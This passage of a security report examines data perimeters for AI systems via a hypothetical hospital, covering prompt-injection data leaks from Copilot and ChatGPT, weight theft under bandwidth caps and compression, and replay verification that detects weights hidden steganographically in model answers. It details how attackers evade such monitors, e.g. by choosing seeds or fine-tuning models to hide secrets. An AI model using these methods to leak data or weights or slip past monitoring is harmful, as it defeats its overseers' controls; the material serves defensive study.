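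The perimeter works independently of ordinary permissions. Google Cloud says the perimeter can block access from an unauthorised network even when an administrator has accidentally exposed the data, and can prevent stolen credentials from working outside the perimeter. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls*, customers can also apply it to AI datasets, training jobs and the endpoints that serve models.

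A hospital could use the rules to let its researchers read public medical datasets but not write to them. It should first run the perimeter in "dry run" mode, which records the requests it would have refused without refusing them. That would show whether a mistaken rule would disconnect the clinical system from its own search database.

Google acknowledges that the perimeter doesn't block other companies' services on the internet, which leaves a large gap. A server with a default route could still upload the weights to a file-sharing site outside Google. The hospital needs the perimeter to control transfers within Google's cloud, and the allowlist, the proxy and the absence of a default route to control all other transfers.

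The perimeter also only partly protects metadata, such as storage bucket names. Google warns that users may be able to copy metadata without a check against the perimeter's policy. Staff should therefore keep patients' names out of bucket names as well as training-job names.

A perimeter doesn't work with every Google service, and it can't control some operations even in supported services. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* refers customers to a list of those operations. Google recommends putting an unsupported service in a separate project outside the perimeter. This keeps the boundary intact, but any data the service needs then has to leave the perimeter, so the hospital should avoid such services for patient records.

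Neither company's perimeter deals with misuse inside the boundary. For example, a receptionist who can open every patient's file meets all three of AWS's conditions. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* notes that customers must still decide in detail who can access what.

### Keeping requests in the approved region

According to AWS's guide, a private endpoint carries requests only to services in its own region. If a program in Frankfurt writes a file to a bucket in Virginia, the request doesn't go through the Frankfurt endpoint, so the endpoint's policy doesn't apply. This gap most helps the intruder with an outside login, because the endpoint's policy was what stopped that intruder from copying the data.

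In the hospital's network the request would fail anyway, since there is no default route. It could succeed if the hospital had a proxy that allowed every AWS address. AWS suggests three remedies:

- The proxy can refuse other regions by reading the region from the hostname, which it can do without decrypting anything. AWS's global services are an exception because their names don't include a region.
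- The hospital can create an endpoint in each region it uses and set its name lookups to direct requests there.
- A local proxy can pass requests to a second proxy in the destination region, which sends them through that region's endpoint.

The hospital approves only EU regions, so it should refuse any other region. The other two methods suit a group that deliberately works in several regions.

A request sent to a European hostname enters the provider's network in Europe, but a GPU elsewhere may process it. Companies that host AI models often offer both an endpoint tied to one region and a service that sends each request wherever there is spare capacity. The flexible service reduces delays at busy times, but the provider may move the request to another region after it has passed the hospital's proxy. This problem doesn't arise with the hospital's own inference server. If the hospital used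 a hosted model to create its embeddings, or as a standby during an outage, it would have to choose the regional endpoint and get a contractual commitment about where processing happens.

Backups can leave the region without crossing the hospital's network. When an administrator turns on replication to another region, the provider copies the data between its own data centres. The hospital should restrict who can change this setting and check regularly where the copies are.

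Support access can expose data outside the boundary. If an engineer outside the EU views a memory dump from the inference server, whatever is on the screen has in practice left the EU, even though the file is still in Frankfurt. The hospital can require approval for each support session and remove patient data from files before attaching them to a support ticket.

Telemetry is easier to overlook because it runs automatically. A crash report may include server memory that contains a prompt or retrieved passage, so the hospital should turn off automatic reports or send them to its own collection server. AWS customers can also set up a filter that forwards logs to another account, so the guide suggests a program that detects new filters and removes any that send logs outside the organisation.

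### Assistants that can fetch pages and call tools

Many AI applications can search email, open web pages, write files or run code. These abilities let an outsider influence what the application sends. Suppose the hospital's assistant reads referral letters from other clinics and fetches treatment guidelines from the web. An attacker could send a letter that instructs the assistant to include a patient's history in its next web request. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require the attacker to break into any system.

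In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally as a "lethal trifecta". He explained that language models can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from instructions in the material they read, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. The hospital needs the private data, and its assistant has to read untrusted letters to help with referrals, so external communication is the easiest of the three to remove.

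A data perimeter offers limited protection here because the assistant works with a doctor's permissions from the hospital's network, so it passes the checks on identity and network. Only the check on the destination can still block a transfer. In a series of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email and office documents, researchers got past that check by sending data through services that Microsoft had allowed.

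Aim Labs disclosed the first, EchoLeak, in June 2025. A planted message could make Copilot put private information into the address of an image, which the user's email or chat program would then load automatically. Microsoft had tried to prevent this with a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a page can load material. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so the data went to Teams and then on to the attacker. Microsoft had assumed that data sent to its own service would stay there. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that Microsoft patched it without any action from users, and that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

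A year later, the security company Varonis found a similar problem, SearchLeak, in Copilot's search tool for businesses. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that SearchLeak exposed emails, calendar entries and files. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site, which many link scanners would trust. The attack worked because the browser began loading images while Copilot was still writing its answer, and Microsoft made the answer safe only once it was finished. It also relied on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was an allowed source of images and could fetch pictures from other sites.

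Microsoft patched SearchLeak and rated it critical. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) advised companies to treat any allowed site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exit for data. This test is demanding because many useful services fetch such addresses, including those that preview links, translate pages or check files for viruses.

The SearchLeak patch closed off Bing only temporarily. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to get data out of Copilot. Simonovich's team at Cato Networks, which included the discoverers of EchoLeak, had found them. An attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions.

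The first ReLeak route again used images and Bing, this time without a click. The second used Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot created. Microsoft's servers processed those files in the background and contacted addresses inside them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. Someone watching only the conversation would have missed it. The third route used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in an isolated sandbox. Microsoft promised in its documentation that the sandbox had no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but the researchers sent data directly from it to an outside server.

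Faisal (2026) reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's fixes confirm that the flaws were real.

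A proxy at the hospital would have done little against ReLeak. In the Bing attack, the proxy would have received a request to a familiar search engine. In the other two attacks, the data left from Microsoft's servers and never crossed the hospital's network. A customer of a hosted assistant depends on the provider's egress controls, and can protect its data mainly by limiting what the assistant can read.

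Turning off an assistant's outside connections is sensible, but the restriction has to cover the rest of the application too. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing requests to reduce leaks from prompt injection. The security company Check Point bypassed it through ChatGPT's web page preview feature, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). A preview could open a pop-up window that the restrictions didn't cover, which exposed chat data. In the desktop application, the attack could work without a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

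Our hospital has more control because it runs its own model and application. It could show answers as plain text, so that a nurse's browser never loads an image from an address the model wrote. It could store approved guidelines internally instead of letting the assistant open web pages. If doctors want the assistant to send email, it could show them the full message and recipient first, although a busy doctor may approve a bad one. The assistant should run code only on a machine with no route out and no access to a general name resolver, so that a flaw in the sandbox doesn't give the code direct internet access.

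### What inspection can't see

A decrypting proxy removes the encryption on a connection, but can't remove encryption that the sender applied to the file beforehand. Such a file looks like random bytes, as do the hospital's own encrypted backups, and compressed files look similar. It makes more sense for the hospital to allow unreadable files only from its backup program and only to its backup account than to refuse them all, which would also stop the backups.

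Scanners that check incoming text have the same weakness. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on the Grok assistant that got past such scanners by hiding its instructions in encrypted text.

DLP rules can miss sensitive data even when it isn't encrypted. A rule that searches for names or patient numbers won't find them in an embedding, and a doctor can describe a patient's psychiatric history in words that match no pattern. Automatic tools can also miss obvious identifiers, as happened in the Yale study. Stricter rules would catch more, but they would also block more legitimate messages, and staff who can't send a referral through the approved system may use their personal email.

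A model's answers are especially hard to inspect because many are supposed to contain patient information, and the model could also hide other data in them. A large theft is easier to notice because the hospital can still measure how much data each machine sends, and encrypting a 140-gigabyte file doesn't make it smaller.

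## Can a cap on outbound traffic stop the theft of weights?

A low enough cap on outbound traffic can make the theft of a large model take months instead of hours. Model weights are so much larger than text answers that a link fast enough for the answers may be far too slow for the weights. The cap works without detecting stolen data, so encrypting the weights first doesn't help the thief.

Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in February 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He estimated a chance of about 60% that restricting uploads and compressing a model's answers would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

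### How low does the cap have to be?

A model with one trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link of 10 megabits per second would take about 18.5 days. Researchers have compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per weight with little loss on one test. If a thief could compress the larger model as much, it would take up 144 gigabytes and sending it would take 1.3 days.

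| Usable outbound capacity | Full model (2 TB) | Compressed model (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 6 months | 13 days |
| 36 kbit/s | 14 years | 1 year |

A thief must therefore be limited to about 36 kilobits per second, slower than a late-1990s telephone modem, to keep the full compressed copy from leaving within a year. If legitimate answers always fill nine-tenths of the link, the cap on total traffic can be ten times that, or about 360 kilobits per second.

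The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that hold the weights. If 10,000 servers each had their own limit of 36 kbit/s, an attacker who controlled all of them could take a different slice of the model from each and have the whole compressed copy in under an hour. The cap also has to run on separate equipment, because an intruder who controls a server can switch off any limit that runs on it.

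The cap must be high enough to let users receive their answers. If 5,000 of our hospital's staff each receive ten pages of text a day, the answers average 14 kbit/s. An intruder who used all of that capacity would need about two and a half years to remove the 140-gigabyte model, or 67 days if it were compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Staff don't spread their questions evenly over the day, so the hospital would have to allow short bursts within a fixed daily total. The cap also protects the hospital less than these figures suggest, because the base model is public and a thief needs only the much smaller adapter.

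A public chatbot is much harder to protect with a traffic cap. Serving ten pages each to 100 million users takes about 280 Mbit/s, and a thief using that capacity could copy the compressed trillion-weight model in 69 minutes.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its ASL-3 protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the weights are kept. The company had added more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, but it considered the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

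Anthropic claimed modest benefits at the time. Setting the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Its security systems could also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Its stated aim was to use the size of the weights "to create a security advantage". It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

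The 2025 controls therefore seem more like an alarm than a cap that would hold for a year. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still described the controls as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the next edition, found egress limits still among the ten controls listed. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits have improved.

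Anthropic had also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. A May 2026 entry in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported doubts that this was feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

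### A formula for the time to theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled an attacker who has to smuggle weights out inside a chatbot's answers. The attacker already controls the inference server and can read the weights, but can't walk out with a drive. The provider inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the model in the answers sent to them. The theft takes *T* days:

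*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

- *M* is the size of the model in bits before compression.
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 32-fold compression means *c* = 1/32.
- *E* is the number of bits the average user receives per day.
- *N* is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
- *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

If the provider has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the attack each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

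Brown and colleagues based their estimates on a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits. They assumed that an attacker could run up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and hide data in up to a tenth of the output. Putting those upper limits into the formula gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | *E* | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
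|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 240,000 bits | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12 million bits | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million bits | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion bits | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With text alone and a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%. These figures depend heavily on the guess for *p*. If the provider had a 1% chance of catching the attack each day, the 83% figure would fall to 15%. The model also keeps *p* the same however fast the attacker sends data, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

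The assumed number of accounts also favors the attacker. With 2,000 fake accounts instead of 200,000, stealing the compressed model through text would take 51 years. The assumed 32-fold compression leaves only half a bit per weight, slightly less than in any of the researchers' question-answering tests on compressed models. At 1.15 bits per weight, the text-only theft would take 431 days with all 200,000 accounts.

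The type of output matters more than compression does. Adding a single image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold. A provider can avoid most of this increase by keeping its language model's weights on servers that send out only text and producing images and speech on other machines. Brown and colleagues recommend limiting transfers between the two groups of machines, since a fast internal connection would give the attacker access to the larger outbound channel again.

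### How far can a thief compress the weights?

AI companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to 8 or even 4 bits per weight. They can't go much further because the compressed model must still run quickly. A thief can compress the weights much more and spend time repairing the damage later.

Brown and colleagues divide each layer's weights into small groups and replace each group with the nearest entry in a list called a codebook. For example, an 8-bit number can identify any entry in a list of 256, so if each entry stands for eight weights, storage takes one bit per weight, plus the space for the list. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, one to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds the approximate weights and trains them further on ordinary text.

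The researchers tested this on two open-weight Qwen2 models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. They compared it with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that still have to run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per weight | Brown and colleagues | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original scored 56.5%) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
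| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (original scored 70.5%) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.52 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. The repair training can't explain why the loss was so small, because it used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, and a model with random weights still scored no better than chance after the same training.

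Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, as did an earlier version of the work, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. If the server already stores its weights at 4 bits, the thief could shrink them only about 3.5-fold. The compressed model also gave the correct next token in ordinary web text about a third less probability on average, so MMLU understates the damage.

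The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits. But the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the experiment can't show whether bigger models are harder to compress. Someone who stole a model worth billions could also afford much more repair training.

Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to fully test what the compressed model could still do, and small errors in the weights can add up over many layers. If the estimate held, our hospital's model would fit into less than a gigabyte, and the one-year cap for a trillion-weight model would drop from 36 kbit/s to about 3 kbit/s.

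### Changing the weights themselves

A provider can also alter its weights to make them harder to steal or easier to trace. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, with mixed results.

Extra training can make a model harder to compress. Compression exploits similarities among weights, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for similar rows of weights. This made the model only 3–10% harder to compress. At the upper end, a theft that would have taken 30 days might take 33.

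A "moving target" defence keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, uses two tables of weights, *Q* and *K*, through their product *Q*ᵀ*K*. The server can pick any invertible table *O* and replace *K* with *OK* and *Q* with (*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*Q*. The product stays the same because the two changes cancel:

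((*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*Q*)ᵀ(*OK*) = *Q*ᵀ*O*⁻¹*OK* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

If the server changes *O* every few minutes, pieces of the tables stolen at different times no longer fit together. But the attacker can also compute the product, which never changes, and use it to convert the pieces into a common form. Brown and colleagues got one layer working again this way with little computation. Relearning every layer at once was much harder, but they still concluded that the defence is insufficient on its own.

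They were most hopeful about forensic watermarks, which help trace a theft instead of slowing it. The provider hides a 128-bit message in each copy of the model by making small changes to randomly chosen weights. The message records where and when that copy was in use, and an error-correcting code lets it survive some damage. Marking a layer took a tenth of a second on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. After the researchers trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and they could still recover the whole message.

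That is a mild test, because Brown and colleagues did not try to remove the watermark and report only that it survived further training. A thief who followed their method would first replace nearly every weight with an approximation, which could make the watermark harder to read. The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the message, so the watermark would not expose a government that kept the model inside its own data centre. The watermark would be more useful to our hospital if it lent its model to several partners and one of the copies appeared online.

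### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues make a bandwidth cap central to their draft standard for resisting the most capable states. The AI company would do its most sensitive development on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, all systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, inference and research into how the model works, would sit inside a "weight enclave". Hardware at the enclave's boundary would limit how fast data could leave, even if nobody detected the theft.

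The draft suggests several ways to keep the limit low without stopping work:

- deleting the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answer
- combining experimental results inside the enclave before sending them
- moving tools that need a lot of data into the enclave
- sending out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out

All this assumes that the model is much larger than the results people need from it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company would need other controls if that stopped being true.

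Each enclave must stay within a single facility. A company can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly over a network, since a fast link would let the weights bypass the cap. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, so the security of this route depends on the encryption and on who holds the key.

The single-facility rule could be very expensive for companies that want to train one model across several data centres. The sites have to exchange weight updates during training, and an uncompressed update can be as large as the model. Sending one 2 TB update through a 36 kbit/s cap would take 14 years. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training might be infeasible, or might need a very different method. In their one speculative example, sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) synchronise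 once a day by transporting drives. They have also asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state, because links that could might allow a less drastic rule.

The draft leaves the cap's value open because it depends on the size of the model and on the threat. The compression results show that the right cap could differ more than tenfold depending on how far a thief can compress the weights, which makes it hard to choose one. The company also has to decide how long the weights need protection. It might accept six months if its next model will make this one obsolete, but a hospital would need far longer.

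OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the contributors they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in it, so the acknowledgments aren't evidence that either company has adopted the caps.

### Making the answers smaller

A company that serves the public has to let its models' answers out, but it can compress each answer before sending it through the capped link. A machine on the other side would expand the answer for the customer. The company could then set the cap lower without slowing the service.

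*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a language model's answers can be compressed. In its simplest method, which loses no information, the sending and receiving machines run the same small language model, which predicts each token of the answer from the ones before it. A token the model gave probability *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits to send, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. On real chatbot conversations, an ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Adding adapters trained on particular subjects reduced it to 9%.

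Customers don't usually need an exact sequence of words, so the researchers also asked the large model to restate its answers as briefly as possible, then compressed the restated versions. On mathematics and coding problems, this reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size.

The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected server drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model on the server answers each question with a single bit, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the capped link, because the server can run an identical copy of the small model to generate the same questions. In the tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the questions and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 answered them.

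With ten bits of help, Haiku solved 23–72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved on the easier benchmarks, and 7–38% on the harder ones. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems. Haiku could make much of that improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of such problems on a set of school mathematics, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On a set of competition mathematics, it solved 11% alone and 7% with Opus's help. A blog post about the research, *text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, acknowledges that the question method isn't ready for real use.

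The post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB, so without compression, a cap at that rate would delay the theft by about a day. But the thief can also compress the weights. If the model has a trillion weights at 8 bits each, reducing them to 1.15 bits each leaves 144 gigabytes to steal.

| How answers cross the link | Answers per day | Time to steal 1 TB | Time to steal 144 GB |
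|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 1 day | 3.5 hours |
| Compressed without loss (9%) | 90 GB | 11 days | 1.6 days |
| Shortened, then compressed (3%) | 30 GB | 33 days | 4.8 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers (0.06–0.4%) | 0.6–4 GB | 8 months to 4.6 years | 5 weeks to 8 months |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the researchers measured the 9% on general conversations and the other ratios on test problems. The last row also assumes that the question method works for every answer, which it doesn't. With today's practical methods, compressing the answers does little more than offset the thief's compression of the weights.

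These times assume that the thief uses the entire link, which would make every customer's request fail. A reader of the blog post commented that somebody would surely notice within a day, and its author agreed. A careful thief would use only a small share of the link. At one-tenth, the 1.6 days in the table become 16, and the provider's chance of stopping the theft depends on whether it can find stolen data among genuine answers.

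## Can a provider detect weights hidden in a model's answers?

A provider can catch a fast leak within a few answers by comparing them with the output of a trusted copy of the model. It may miss a slow leak, and even a leak far too slow to send out the weights can expose the key that decrypts them. The attacker in this section controls the inference server and can read everything in its memory, but has to send data out through the model's answers because the provider has closed or capped the other routes.

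### How an answer carries hidden data

A language model often has several acceptable next words. If "stable" and "unchanged" would both suit a sentence about a patient, a compromised server can send one bit by choosing between them, and an accomplice with an ordinary account can read the bit. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography.

The provider could search the model's answers for long strings of numbers, or for text that a language model finds improbable. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a capable attacker can pass both tests by keeping the wording natural. They also cite a 2002 theorem which implies that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hiding method can evade any efficient test of the text, though it may be too slow to use.

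Their defence therefore checks how the server chose each token. A server's "random" choices come from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed series of numbers. Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can work out which token the server should have chosen.

### Replaying an answer on a trusted machine

The check has five steps:

1. A gateway between the inference server and its users logs each prompt, answer and seed, and the version of the model.
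2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and answer together, which gives a score for every possible token at every position.
4. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position.
5. It compares those tokens with the ones the user received and scores any mismatches.

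In step 3, the verifier keeps the user's version of the text even after a mismatch. If it wrote its own answer instead, one different word could change the rest of the answer and make every later token look suspicious. Reading a finished answer is also three to ten times faster than writing one, because the GPU can process all the positions at once.

The provider needs to replay only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such answer. A sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100.

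Many servers choose tokens by the Gumbel-max rule, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, also use for their checks. The server picks the token *i* with the largest total:

ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit, the model's raw score for the token. *T* is the temperature, which makes the choices more varied when it is higher, and *g*ᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. Suppose *T* is 1 and the model is describing a patient's condition:

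| Token | Logit | Probability before the seed is known | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 2.0 | 55% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| improving | 1.5 | 33% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| unchanged | 0.5 | 12% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Only "improving" matches the seed. Somebody who saw only the text would also find "stable" and "unchanged" plausible, and the choice among the three words could carry more than one bit. If the user received "stable", the verifier would record a mismatch with a gap of 0.3. For "unchanged", the gap would be 1.6.

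Other ways of checking a server are slower or miss this attack. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that mathematically proves each calculation. It took about 2,646 seconds per token on a small Llama model, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days. Comparing fingerprints of the model's internal numbers takes much less computation, but a compromised server could write any text and then compute valid fingerprints for it.

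### Why do honest servers produce mismatches?

Two uncompromised machines can compute slightly different logits for the same model and input because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, then adds that to 100, the result is 101.

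The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU that splits a lone request's sum between two processing units. With four requests, it gives each unit whole sums, which changes the order. Different GPU models and software also add in different orders. A change in order can have a larger effect in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, because a tiny difference can change which parts a token goes through.

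These differences usually matter only when two tokens nearly tie. If the random number for "stable" had been 0.395, its total would have been 2.395 against 2.400 for "improving", and rounding could have reversed the order. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched on replay, and that there were typically only two or three candidates where they differed.

Repeated answers from a commercial service can vary more than those from a machine the researcher controls. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the texts, every answer that reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model on their own system.

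A provider could remove most of this noise, but doing so would greatly reduce its servers' throughput. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published GPU routines in 2025 that always add numbers in the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the initial loss of throughput at about 61.5%, and the loss with a later version in the serving software SGLang at about 34%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a reproducible answer can force the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. Zhao and colleagues got 15–324% more throughput than such routines by keeping the size of each batch fixed, but they don't promise identical results on different hardware.

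Software sold as deterministic may also produce mismatches. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. On one small Gemma model, all four set-ups produced some mismatches in every kind of test. The researchers' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. If a provider could make its servers and verifier agree exactly, any mismatch would justify an alarm. Until then, it has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and an attacker can hide data within that tolerance.

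### How much can still get through?

Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much data an attacker could hide, instead of testing particular attacks. At each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept. If it accepts *n* tokens, the attacker can send at most log₂ *n* bits there, so one acceptable token allows no hidden data, two allow one bit and eight allow three.

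The tests covered four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. The baseline was a server that could send any token in its vocabulary, so each token could carry about 16 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut this to less than 0.5% of the baseline, or about 0.08 bits per token. That would slow the theft of a 1 TB model at least 200-fold, from one day to more than 200 days.

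The paper is inconsistent about two of the figures behind this result. Its abstract gives the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged, as below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The correct figure is probably 0.01%, because the paper plots the rate in percent. The paper also assumes "1000Gb" of traffic a day. Stealing 1 TB would take eight days at 1000 gigabits a day, so the one-day figure is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes.

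The 200-fold figure probably overstates the benefit over simpler defences. An attacker who used all 16 bits per token would produce gibberish, which a basic filter would catch, so a realistic attacker would be much slower even if the provider replayed nothing. If the attacker could compress the 1 TB model to 144 GB, the 200 days would also fall to 29. However, 0.08 bits per token is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attacks to achieve much less. They estimate that only about 2% of positions offer a real choice, usually between two tokens. That would allow about 0.02 bits per token if the attacker had no time to search for answers with more such positions.

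All these limits depend on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs honestly and can't leak the weights itself.
- The log records every answer that leaves, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check.
- Each answer corresponds to a real request.
- The attacker can't send data in other ways, such as by varying the delay between words.
- The attacker can't choose the random numbers.

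The last assumption conflicts with the main threat model, in which outside attackers can set the seeds in their own requests. An attacker who could choose the seed could use it to select words that carry the message, and the replay would match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that providers not let users set seeds and instead generate the randomness from a secret key.

The defence also assumes that the trusted model has not itself been trained to hide messages. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes fine-tuning five open-weight models to take 32-bit secrets from their prompts and hide them in natural-looking answers. If the hospital had downloaded a model altered like this, its verifier would run the same altered weights, reproduce the hidden message and find no mismatch.

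Replay can be useful even when nobody is attacking. Karvonen and colleagues used it to detect, in at most 300 tokens, a provider running a cheaper, 4-bit version of a model. They also mention an Anthropic bug that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both their paper and the one by Rinberg and colleagues, but neither paper reports results from Anthropic's own servers.

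### Adding up evidence across many answers

If a single flagged token can trigger an alarm, even a very low false-positive rate causes frequent false alarms. At 0.01% per token, about 5% of 500-token answers with no hidden weights would contain a flagged token, and 250 such answers would contain about 12 flagged tokens in total. A provider therefore needs a rule for combining weak evidence, and Rinberg and colleagues left each provider to design its own.

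Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, proposed such a rule in October 2026. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch, and how close the top two tokens were when it happened. A mismatch in a near-tie is weak evidence because rounding can explain it, whereas one with a wide gap is more suspicious. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by:

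1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a gap above a set threshold and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. λ works like the size of a bet, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers.

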